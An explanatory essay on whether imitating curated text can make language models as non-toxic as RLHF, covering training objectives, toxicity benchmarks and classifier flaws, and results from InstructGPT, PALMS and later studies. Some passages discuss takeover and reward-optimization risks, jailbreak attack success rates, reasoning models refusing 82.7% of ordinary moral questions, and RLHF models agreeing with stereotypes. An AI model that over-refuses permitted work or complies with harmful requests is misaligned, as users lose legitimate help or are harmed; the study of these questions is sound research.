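# Can imitating curated text make language models as non-toxic as human feedback does?

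## What base models imitate and what feedback training changes

A language model is a program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by drawing one token from those probabilities, appending it and repeating. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. A base model is the result of this stage, before any further training for behaviour. Base models sometimes write insults, slurs and threats. Chat assistants usually do so less, and most of them have gone through a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training pushes it toward the ones they prefer.

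The second stage of training, which uses human feedback, usually introduces both better text to imitate and a new training objective. The better text alone might explain the difference in toxicity. It is therefore an open question whether a model trained only to imitate text that someone has chosen, cleaned or labelled can end up as non-toxic as one trained with human feedback.

### The imitation objective

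Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, describe pretraining as teaching models to imitate internet text, and the mathematics justifies the verb. Take a document $x$ made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and a model $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters that maximize

$$\log \pi_\theta(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

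added up over all the documents. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is maximum likelihood estimation, or the imitation objective. It has no term for whether the document is true, useful or kind.

Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, reach the same objective from another direction. Let $P$ be the distribution that the training text comes from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, is here

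$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\log P(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\log \pi_\theta(x)].$$

The first term depends only on the text, so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the average log-likelihood. The divergence reaches zero only when $\pi_\theta = P$. A perfectly trained model would therefore write toxic passages exactly as often as the source of its training text does.

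In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) scored two web corpora with Perspective API, a classifier whose toxicity score estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely people are to see a text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. In WebText, the corpus on which OpenAI pretrained GPT-2, 4.3% of documents scored 0.5 or higher, compared with 2.1% in an open-source replica of that corpus. A model that fitted WebText perfectly and wrote whole documents from scratch would therefore produce a toxic one about once every 23 attempts.

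The objective also penalizes leaving such documents out. If a model gives zero probability to a passage that occurs in the text, the logarithm is minus infinity and the divergence is infinite. By the same formula, cutting the total probability of toxic documents from 4.3% to 0.1% adds at least 0.12 nats per document to the divergence (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). This penalty is small but never zero, and it grows without limit as the probability of toxic text approaches zero.

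These are averages over whole documents, and a prompt can greatly change the odds of toxic text. Web comments that start out hostile usually stay hostile, so a model that predicts web text well should continue them the same way. Gehman and colleagues found that even innocuous prompts had roughly a 50% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries.

Toxicity is one case of a wider problem with imitation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers may want a model to be aware of the misconception, but they don't want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers. Plain imitation can't separate the two, because the model learns how likely people are to write something and then writes it with the same probability.

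### From demonstrations to rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the imitation objective and changes only the text, which is $x$ in the formula above. Developers continue training a base model on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on these demonstrations, with about 13,000 training prompts.

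For RLHF as Ouyang and colleagues practised it, that was the first of three steps.

In the second step the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. From these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, the team trained a reward model: a network $r_\phi$ that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number. The numbers get their meaning from comparisons. If $y_w$ is the answer that people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, training fits the reward model so that

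$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A large gap in reward thus corresponds to near-certainty about which answer people would pick.

In the third step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its scores go up. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, the objective is

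$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model after SFT, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term, the KL penalty. The reward model has learned from only a limited range of text, so if the language model drifts far from that text, a high score may no longer mean that people would like the answer. The penalty limits this drift and also keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies.

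Feedback training differs from imitation in two ways that matter for toxicity. First, this objective scores answers $y$ that the model itself wrote, so a low score on a toxic answer makes the model less likely to write it again. The imitation objective uses only other people's text, so it lowers the probability of a bad answer only indirectly, by raising the probability of good ones.

The other difference is the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose the reference model writes toxic answers 4.3% of the time (the WebText figure, used here only as an illustration), and a new model behaves identically except that it never writes them. Its divergence from the reference is $-\ln(1 - 0.043)$, or about 0.044 nats. If the pretraining objective were applied with the reference model's answers as the text to imitate, the same omission would make the loss infinite. The RLHF penalty is small for dropping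 a rare behaviour and large for taking up one that the reference model almost never shows.

RLHF is not in itself a detoxification method, because the reward model can only penalize what the raters penalized. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to prioritize helpfulness when comparing answers for training, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The resulting models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text. The final InstructGPT models were also still trained partly to imitate web text. The team added a term to the RLHF objective that rewards high likelihood on the pretraining data, because performance on standard language benchmarks had dropped without it.

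Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparison pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO still applies the KL constraint implicitly, through the reference model.

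Developers have since added other techniques to these three steps, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats as the canonical core of a broader "post-training" suite. Several of these techniques may therefore shape how a current assistant behaves. Chaudhari and colleagues call SFT "behaviorist" because it replicates behaviour that people find desirable without modelling what makes it desirable. They call RLHF "cognition-driven" because developers assume that a reward function underlies people's judgments, try to recover that function, and then optimize the model for it.

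### Three ways to imitate better text

Anyone who wants a less toxic model without optimizing a reward can intervene on the text at three points.

- In fine-tuning on curated demonstrations, developers take an ordinary base model, apply SFT with well-behaved examples, and stop there.
- In data filtering, they score the documents before pretraining, throw out those that a classifier judges toxic or harmful, and pretrain on the rest.
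- In conditional training, they keep all the text but mark each piece of it as good or bad during pretraining, and then have the finished model write with the "good" mark as its context.

Conditional training, the last of these, is a borderline case. It meets the definition of the imitation objective above because it maximizes the log-likelihood of given text, including the labels, and the model never receives a score for an answer it writes during training. But the labels come from a reward function (for toxicity, a classifier), and Korbak and colleagues, who tested the method, present it as a move beyond imitation learning.

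### The argument

People who think that imitation can do the job are usually also making a claim about causes. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Base models are more toxic than models trained with human feedback.
2. Models trained by imitation on curated text reach the same low toxicity as models trained with human feedback.
3. If premises 1 and 2 are true, the cause of base-model toxicity is the text that the models imitated and not the imitation objective.

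If all three premises hold, the text is to blame. The first two can be tested by measurement. The second is a strong claim because it includes the words "the same", and a weaker version would be only that curated text helps.

Premise 3 has the form of a controlled experiment. Keep the objective fixed, change the text, and if the toxicity goes away then the text was responsible. It relies on a distinction that Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, drew between two kinds of mistake a designer can make. One is to supply data that does not reflect what people want, and their example is the web corpora used to pretrain large language models. The other lies in the design of the training process and would cause trouble whatever the data contained. Premise 3 assigns base-model toxicity to the data. (They list a third kind as well, in which the designer fails to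 specify what the system should do in situations unlike those in training. A hostile prompt could be such a situation for a model that has seen only polite text.)

Ouyang and colleagues seem to make the opposite diagnosis. They attribute toxic and untruthful output to the language modelling objective, which they call "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. But that description includes both an objective (predicting the next token) and a body of text (web pages), so their complaint could be correct without establishing which of the two needs replacing.

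### Why the cause matters

Toxicity is a fairly small harm next to some that AI researchers worry about, but it bears on a larger dispute about whether training a system to imitate people is safer than having it infer what people value and then optimize for that. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) mainly argues for the second approach, but it also gives the basic case for imitation, which is that an agent that imitates well-aligned human behaviour closely enough should be aligned too.

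Cohen and Hutter (2021) formalized this in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action, and with the remaining probability it asks the human demonstrator what to do. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time, its probability under the imitator has an upper bound. This guarantee offers little protection against things the demonstrator does often.

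In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter apply the idea to human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human.

On the other side of the dispute, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that optimizing a reward that departs, even rarely, from the designers' true goals can lead to very bad outcomes. They also doubt that the KL penalty is a reliable safeguard when the reference model is an imitator. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator has to leave some probability on actions its demonstrators would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out, and reinforcement learning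 can then amplify that probability. Their theorem concerns idealized predictors and agents far more capable than today's. When they fine-tuned a real language model with reinforcement learning, they found a milder version of the effect, which they describe as bad but not catastrophic.

Someone persuaded by these arguments has a reason to prefer imitation with no reward optimization afterwards. Base models pose a problem for this view because they are the closest thing to large-scale pure imitators that anyone has built, and they produce more insults than reward-optimized models do. If the three premises hold, the problem is mostly that the models imitated the wrong text, and the remedy is to choose better text. But if imitating good text still leaves more toxicity than RLHF does, then reward optimization contributes something that defenders of imitation would need to get another way.

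*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to generalize beyond the abilities of the people it copies. This usual objection to imitation would be serious for scientific research, but it has little force for toxicity, because many people already write without slurs.

In the post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger raises a different kind of objection. Humans make decisions by planning, so a model that imitates those decisions well should learn an approximate planner, which might pursue goals that no human has. On this view, choosing nicer people to imitate would not remove the danger, because it comes from what a model must learn in order to imitate well.

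## How toxicity is measured and what matching RLHF would require

The first two premises of the argument compare levels of toxicity, and the second holds only if two of those levels are equal. How much we can trust these premises therefore depends on how toxicity is measured. Researchers nearly always use a classifier, because reading hundreds of thousands of model outputs by hand is impractical.

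### What the classifiers count as toxic

Perspective API comes from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also returns separate scores for threats, insults, profanity and attacks on identity, but researchers mostly use the overall toxicity score and count a text as toxic if it scores above some cutoff. Gehman and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5.

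Detoxify, from the content-moderation company Unitary, is the most used open-source alternative to Perspective. The model card for one version, *unbiased toxic roberta*, lists comment datasets from Jigsaw's public competitions as the training data. Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* explains that the people who rated those comments looked for ones that might make them leave a discussion or stop sharing their views. Detoxify therefore measures roughly the same kind of toxicity as Perspective.

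Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They point out that Jigsaw's definition of toxicity requires both rudeness and a likely effect on the reader, while its rating instructions accepted either one alone. They also note that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text. This limit hardly matters for a one-sentence continuation, but Perspective would miss any abuse that comes later in a long chat answer.

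### Toxicity, bias and harmful help

Toxicity in this sense is mostly a matter of tone, so a model can politely endorse a stereotype or explain how to commit a crime without counting as toxic.

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured toxicity and stereotyping in the same models. To measure stereotyping, they showed each model 1,152 biased statements about demographic groups and counted how often it agreed. RLHF hardly changed the toxicity of the models' text, but agreement with the stereotypes rose from below 40% to above 80%, mostly during the SFT stage. They suspect that training on helpful answers made the models more inclined to agree with users in general.

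Researchers usually measure harmful help by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) tested five chat models on toxicity benchmarks and on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Llama2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct each gave toxic replies to 5.9% of toxic prompts, but Llama carried out 3.5% of the HarmBench requests and Mistral carried out 89%.

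Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found a similar difference between compliance and toxicity within one model. The longer they fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary instructions, the more harmful requests it fulfilled, but when it fulfilled requests for hate speech, its answers were on average not much more toxic than before. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports low toxicity scores for most models' replies to jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around safety training), but we therefore can't conclude from those scores that the models refused.

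ToxiGen addresses hate speech that contains no obvious abuse. It contains about 274,000 machine-written sentences, some neutral and some hateful, which researchers use as prompts or as test cases for classifiers. *TriEval* (2026) contrasts this subtler material, which obvious filters miss, with the openly harmful text that RealToxicityPrompts catches. Removing rude passages from a training set could plausibly lower a model's score on RealToxicityPrompts without reducing this subtler kind of hate.

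### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues built the benchmark from sentences in the open-source replica of WebText. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so they drew 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity score. They cut every sentence in half and kept the first half as a prompt, about 12 tokens long on average. Of these prompts, 21,744 were toxic and 77,272 were not. The tested model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens each, and Perspective scores every continuation without its prompt.

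If $s_{ij}$ is the toxicity score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and there are $N$ prompts, then

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{1 \le j \le 25} s_{ij}.$$

The second metric, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher. GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.52 on the others, with toxicity probabilities of 0.87 and 0.50.

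Both metrics are based on the most toxic of 25 continuations, so they are much higher than the rate at which a user would see toxic text. If each continuation independently has the same chance $p$ of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is $1-(1-p)^{25}$, which is about 40% for $p = 2\%$ and about 5% for $p = 0.2\%$. GPT-3's 0.50 on non-toxic prompts would correspond to a $p$ of 2.7%.

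Real prompts vary in risk, however. If half of them always led to toxic text and half never did, the toxicity probability would also be 0.50, but half of all continuations would be toxic. The 2.7% is the lowest average rate compatible with GPT-3's result.

Toxicity probability is also a poor way to compare models that are already very toxic, because doubling $p$ from 10% to 20% raises it only from 93% to 99.6%.

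Toxicity probability also depends on the number of attempts. Li and colleagues sampled five continuations per prompt, as does HELM, a public benchmark that ranks many language models. If each continuation has a $p = 2\%$ chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability is about 10% with five attempts and 40% with 25. Comparing a five-attempt figure with a 25-attempt figure from another paper would therefore show a fourfold improvement even if the models were equally toxic.

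### Where the classifiers go wrong

When Gehman and colleagues rated text themselves, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 web documents but on only 80% of 100 passages written by GPT-2, and the correlation between their ratings and its scores dropped from 0.83 to 0.65. Perspective was trained on human comments, and it seems to be less reliable on machine-written text, which is what these experiments use it to score.

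Some of Perspective's errors are systematic. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Studies collected by Hartmann and colleagues report that it over-flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs but misses much of the hate aimed at minorities, so filters built on it disproportionately remove minority speech. In one comparison, an abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. A model could therefore lower its toxicity score by avoiding certain dialects or any mention of gay people, without insulting people any less.

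Researchers also disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrates its model. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated it on a dataset that was half toxic. If a score of 0.5 means a 50% chance that a text is toxic in such a dataset, then by Bayes' rule it means only about a 5% chance in a collection where 5% of the texts are toxic.

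False alarms matter most when models rarely write toxic text. Suppose a classifier catches all toxic text but wrongly flags 1% of harmless text. A model that never writes anything toxic would get a toxicity probability of 22% over 25 attempts, and a model with a true rate of 0.2% would get 26%. Most of the measured toxicity would be classifier error, and the two models would look nearly equal.

The Perspective classifier has also changed over time. In February 2023, after Jigsaw had retrained it without a clear announcement, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used it to rescore the RealToxicityPrompts texts (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number of prompts classed as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676 (a drop of 46% by those counts, though the paper gives it as 49%).

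Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the outputs of the 37 models in HELM. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its share only fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. For one detoxification method, published only a few months earlier, expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same text. A new method scored today will therefore tend to look better than it is when compared with a baseline copied from an old paper, so they recommend rescoring all the texts at the same time.

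That remedy will be available only until December 31, 2026, when Jigsaw will stop running Perspective, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. These scores can still serve as a reference for those texts, but they can't be used to evaluate new ones.

Circular grading is the most serious fault in studies of imitation. Hartmann and colleagues describe research that uses Perspective both to filter or label the training text and to grade the model trained on it. Suppose Perspective misses a certain kind of veiled insult. The filter leaves those insults in the training data, the model learns to write them, and Perspective misses them again when it grades the model.

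A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, so Detoxify is a weak check on Perspective because the two share origins. Gugg and colleagues measured how far four classifiers agreed on the same answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Perspective and a ToxiGen classifier, which both look for toxic language, often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.33 on RealToxicityPrompts and 0.08 on ToxiGen. Most other pairs stayed below 0.2, but some of that disagreement is expected because the other two classifiers look for refusals or for compliance with harmful requests, not for rude language.

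### Whether the benchmarks still separate models

RealToxicityPrompts still distinguishes base models from their chat versions, although it dates from 2020 and chat models have improved since. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) tested both kinds of model on prompts from DecodingTrust, a trustworthiness benchmark that draws its toxicity prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

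| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.66 | 0.19 |

These results support the first premise for models newer than GPT-3, although developers choose how to train their "Instruct" models and may not include RLHF. The toxicity probabilities in the same paper are harder to use. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores, but some exceed 98% where the expected maximum is about 0.85, and an average can't be higher than the maximum.

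The older benchmarks barely separate one chat model from another. The five models that Gugg and colleagues tested, all from 2023 and 2024, gave toxic replies to between 0.5% and 5.9% of the toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and to at most 1.5% of ToxiGen's hateful prompts. The RealToxicityPrompts sample had only about 220 toxic prompts, so 5.9% is roughly 13 replies. The same models differed far more on HarmBench, where attack success rates ranged from 3.5% to 89%.

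Small changes to the test can raise the measured toxicity. When Gugg and colleagues asked the models to summarize the toxic prompts, Mistral's rate rose from 5.9% to 24.4%, although an accurate summary of an insult may have to repeat some of it. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models gave toxic responses to ToxiGen prompts 34% to 40% of the time, compared with almost never in the test by Gugg and colleagues. The two studies used different models, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but its size is a reason to distrust any single ToxiGen figure.

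The benchmark's toxic prompts can also still reveal large differences when training disturbs a model's behaviour. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, with the instruction-tuned models they started from. On 1,200 toxic prompts, expected toxicity was 17.7% for the starting models, 41.9% after SFT on reasoning traces and 31.4% after reinforcement learning for reasoning. A system prompt that forbade toxic language lowered the figure to 13.5% for the starting models but only to 40.9% for the SFT models. These results don't test imitation of curated text, because nobody had selected the reasoning traces for low toxicity.

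Toxicity tests rarely cover the newest large systems. Kini and colleagues reviewed technical reports for models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 and found no toxicity evaluations, although most of the reports covered whether the model refuses harmful requests.

### What a fair match requires

A fair test starts with one base model and trains one copy by imitation and another with RLHF. If the base models differ, their pretraining data do too, and nobody can tell whether the data or the training method lowered the toxicity. Li and colleagues used a similar design. They tested four base models with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters before fine-tuning, after SFT on the preferred answers from a public set of human comparisons, and again after reinforcement learning or DPO. Toxicity rose slightly with SFT and fell again with preference training, and the net change was probably within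 the margin of error. They explain the rise by the fact that 5.7% of the preferred answers were toxic, so SFT copied some toxicity. Preference training then removed it because more of the rejected answers, 8.6%, were toxic.

These RLHF models were about as toxic as their base models, so a model trained to imitate curated text could match them with little or no reduction in toxicity. A useful comparison needs an RLHF model that is clearly less toxic than its own base model.

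Both methods have to be tested on the same prompts, including toxic ones. In the table above, the gap between base and instruct models is wider on toxic prompts than on ordinary ones (0.28 against 0.13 for Llama, 0.20 against 0.16 for Mistral), so a test with only polite prompts could understate a remaining difference. System prompts, sampling settings and the number of continuations also need to match, and each method needs more than one training run. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data with five random seeds, the share of harmful requests the resulting models fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% in the most extreme case.

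Toxicity should be scored by a judge that neither training method used. Scoring with Perspective, for example, favours a model pretrained on Perspective-filtered text over an RLHF model whose rewards came from human raters. The best check would be to have people rate a sample of outputs without knowing which model wrote each one.

A model must be useful as well as non-toxic, because one that answers every prompt with a blank line or a polite refusal would score perfectly on toxicity. The model trained on curated text and the RLHF model should therefore write about equally fluent text, do about equally well on ordinary tasks, and refuse harmless requests about equally rarely. Refusals need a separate count because they can rise sharply without reducing toxicity. In the SFT models that Kini and colleagues tested, the refusal rate on ordinary moral questions went from 0.5% to 82.7%, and these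 models also had the highest toxicity.

Finally, researchers have to decide how small a difference in toxicity counts as matching, then collect enough text to tell whether the models are that close. Finding no difference in a small sample is weak evidence that they match. Suppose the RLHF model writes toxic text in 0.2% of continuations and the imitation model in 0.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 12,000 continuations from each model, and more if continuations of the same prompt tend to be similar.

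## Fine-tuning on curated demonstrations

The InstructGPT experiments come close to a fair test of imitation against human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues compared a model that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with its base model, GPT-3, and with two RLHF models. They named one RLHF model PPO, after its reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization. The other, PPO-ptx, was trained with an extra term for pretraining text, and they call this version InstructGPT.

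### The InstructGPT scores

The team drew 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread about evenly over the range of prompt toxicity, and averaged Perspective's scores for the models' outputs. Very toxic prompts make up more of this sample than of the usual one, which inflates the scores. The averages also can't be compared with expected maximum toxicity, which counts only the worst of many attempts. The team ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, and with an instruction to be biased. The largest models, with 175 billion parameters, had these average toxicity scores:

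| Model | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base model) | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| SFT | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| PPO | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.427 |
| PPO-ptx | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, SFT lowered the average toxicity score by 9%, while RLHF barely changed it. When instructed to be respectful, all three fine-tuned models improved on GPT-3 by similar amounts, and SFT alone achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction that PPO-ptx did. The smaller models (1.3 and 6 billion parameters) showed a similar pattern. SFT had the lowest score at every size, except under the respectful instruction, where one of the RLHF models always scored slightly lower.

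The published scores have no error bars, but we can put a limit on the sampling error. A score between 0 and 1 with mean $m$ has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, which is about 0.42 here. With one output for each of 5,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two models is then at most 0.0084. The gap of 0.020 between GPT-3 and SFT is more than twice that, so it is probably real. The gap of 0.003 between SFT and PPO-ptx under the respectful instruction could easily be noise. (This leaves out the variation between training runs, which could be larger.)

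RLHF's poor result in the last column mostly reflects obedience. Ouyang and colleagues found that the RLHF models, when told to be biased, reliably wrote very toxic text even after mild prompts. Labelers had rewarded the models for following instructions, which here meant being biased. The SFT model may have stayed at 0.256 partly because it was worse at following instructions. On ordinary customer prompts, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answer to the SFT model's 73% of the time.

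The team also had people rate outputs for 1,729 of the prompts. The raters judged how toxic each output was, how toxic it was relative to its prompt, how well it continued the prompt, and which output they liked best. They rated the SFT model's outputs the least toxic, but also the worst continuations of the prompts, and liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest the model may have been writing very short or degenerate responses.

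It wouldn't take many empty replies to produce this result. Suppose the SFT model wrote exactly like GPT-3 except that it sometimes returned an empty reply with a toxicity score of zero. It would need to do this on only about 9% of prompts to bring the average down from 0.231 to 0.211. We can't tell from the published averages whether the SFT model learned to continue a hostile sentence politely or just to stop early.

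The SFT model also seems unusual in other ways. The team trained it for 16 passes over the demonstrations because the longer training improved human ratings, although its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass. It also had the strongest preferences on CrowS-Pairs, a test that compares the probabilities a model assigns to two versions of a sentence, one of them more stereotyped. The entropy of its choices, which is highest when a model has no preference, was 0.241, compared with 0.410 for GPT-3 and 0.413 for PPO-ptx. Training 16 times on the same 13,000 demonstrations may have led the model to assign very high probability to a narrow range of text, which could lower both its toxicity score and its entropy.

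Two details also complicate the comparison in the table. Ouyang and colleagues chose the final SFT model by its score from the reward model, so some human preference data influenced the imitation arm. And according to their appendix, the RLHF models started from a different model, trained for two passes over the demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The differences between the SFT and PPO rows therefore reflect differences in imitation training as well as whether a reward was used.

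Even with these problems fixed, the result would be weak evidence for either side, because labelers put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training. Their comparisons did little to train the reward model to penalize insults that the user seemed to want. With no instruction, RLHF barely changed GPT-3's toxicity, so SFT could match it without achieving much. Supporters of RLHF can fairly reply that it wasn't aimed at reducing toxicity. But the demonstrations weren't chosen for politeness either, and SFT still lowered toxicity a little.

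Ouyang and colleagues had labelers mark whether each answer to real customer prompts denigrated a protected group or contained violent or sexual content. Such answers were too rare to show significant differences between models.

Imitation did at least take less computation. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for one day), compared with 60 for PPO-ptx and 3,640 for GPT-3.

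### Eighty written answers

The InstructGPT demonstrations covered whatever customers wanted. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) instead wrote demonstrations to change how GPT-3 handles sensitive subjects, and they needed surprisingly few.

The researchers chose eight categories of sensitive topic and wrote down a position on each. On human characteristics, for example, they wanted the model to treat beauty as subjective and to oppose unhealthy standards of appearance. They then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy of the questions covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, and the other ten covered topics that GPT-3 had handled badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" They used the answers, at most 27,000 words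 in total, to fine-tune versions of GPT-3 with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters.

To check whether any well-written text would have had the same effect, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, with lengths drawn from the same distribution as the curated answers. They asked every model five new questions per category, three times each, for a total of 120 answers per model. They then used Perspective to score the answers for toxicity, severe toxicity, threats and insults, and averaged the four scores.

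The models trained on the 80 answers had consistently lower toxicity scores than the base models. Among the largest models, the control model, which was trained only on good prose, scored lower than the base model, and the model trained on the answers scored lowest. Three raters, who didn't know which model had written each response, judged how well the responses matched the written positions. They gave the models trained on the 80 answers significantly better ratings in every category. On most tests of general ability, the largest of these models stayed within 1% of its base model.

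The human ratings improved with model size, although every model had imitated the same 80 answers. No model could learn much about history, religion or human beauty from 27,000 words. More likely, the large base models could already write measured answers to sensitive questions, and fine-tuning made such answers the default. If so, a base model's toxicity depends partly on which of its many styles it uses, and imitating a few examples can do much to change that style.

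PALMS can't show that imitation matches RLHF, because Solaiman and Dennison trained no RLHF model. Their test questions were neutral in tone and covered the same eight categories as the training answers, which made them a much easier test than a hostile half-sentence from RealToxicityPrompts. The smaller fine-tuned models also still produced words connected with terrorism when prompted to describe Muslims.

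PALMS may not count as pure imitation. After a first round of training, Solaiman and Dennison read the model's outputs on a validation set, looked for weaknesses and improved the training set accordingly. The objective was maximum likelihood throughout, and the model never received a reward. But using people's judgments of the model's outputs to revise its training data is a form of human feedback, and it may be part of why so few examples were enough.

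### Filtered text and hostile prompts

Selecting existing text that a classifier labels harmless takes less work than writing demonstrations by hand. Gehman and colleagues compared fine-tuning on such text with other detoxification methods. According to Solaiman and Dennison's summary, it reduced toxicity more than filters or control tokens (labels that steer a model toward non-toxic text), but some toxicity could remain. The comparison didn't include an RLHF model, so it doesn't show how close fine-tuning comes to human feedback.

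Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, compared filtered imitation with reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the base models Llama-7B and Falcon-7B on a mixture of half Wikipedia text and half ToxiGen, a collection of neutral and hateful sentences about minorities. For imitation, they first removed everything that the ToxiGen classifier labeled toxic. For reinforcement learning, they used the same classifier's confidence score as the reward. They then gave the models ToxiGen prompts and counted how often the classifier labeled the continuation toxic. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge.

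| Model | Toxic continuations, Llama-7B | Toxic continuations, Falcon-7B | MMLU accuracy, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.0% | 14.0% | 35.1% |
| Fine-tuned on filtered text | 21.9% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 9.8% | 33.6% |

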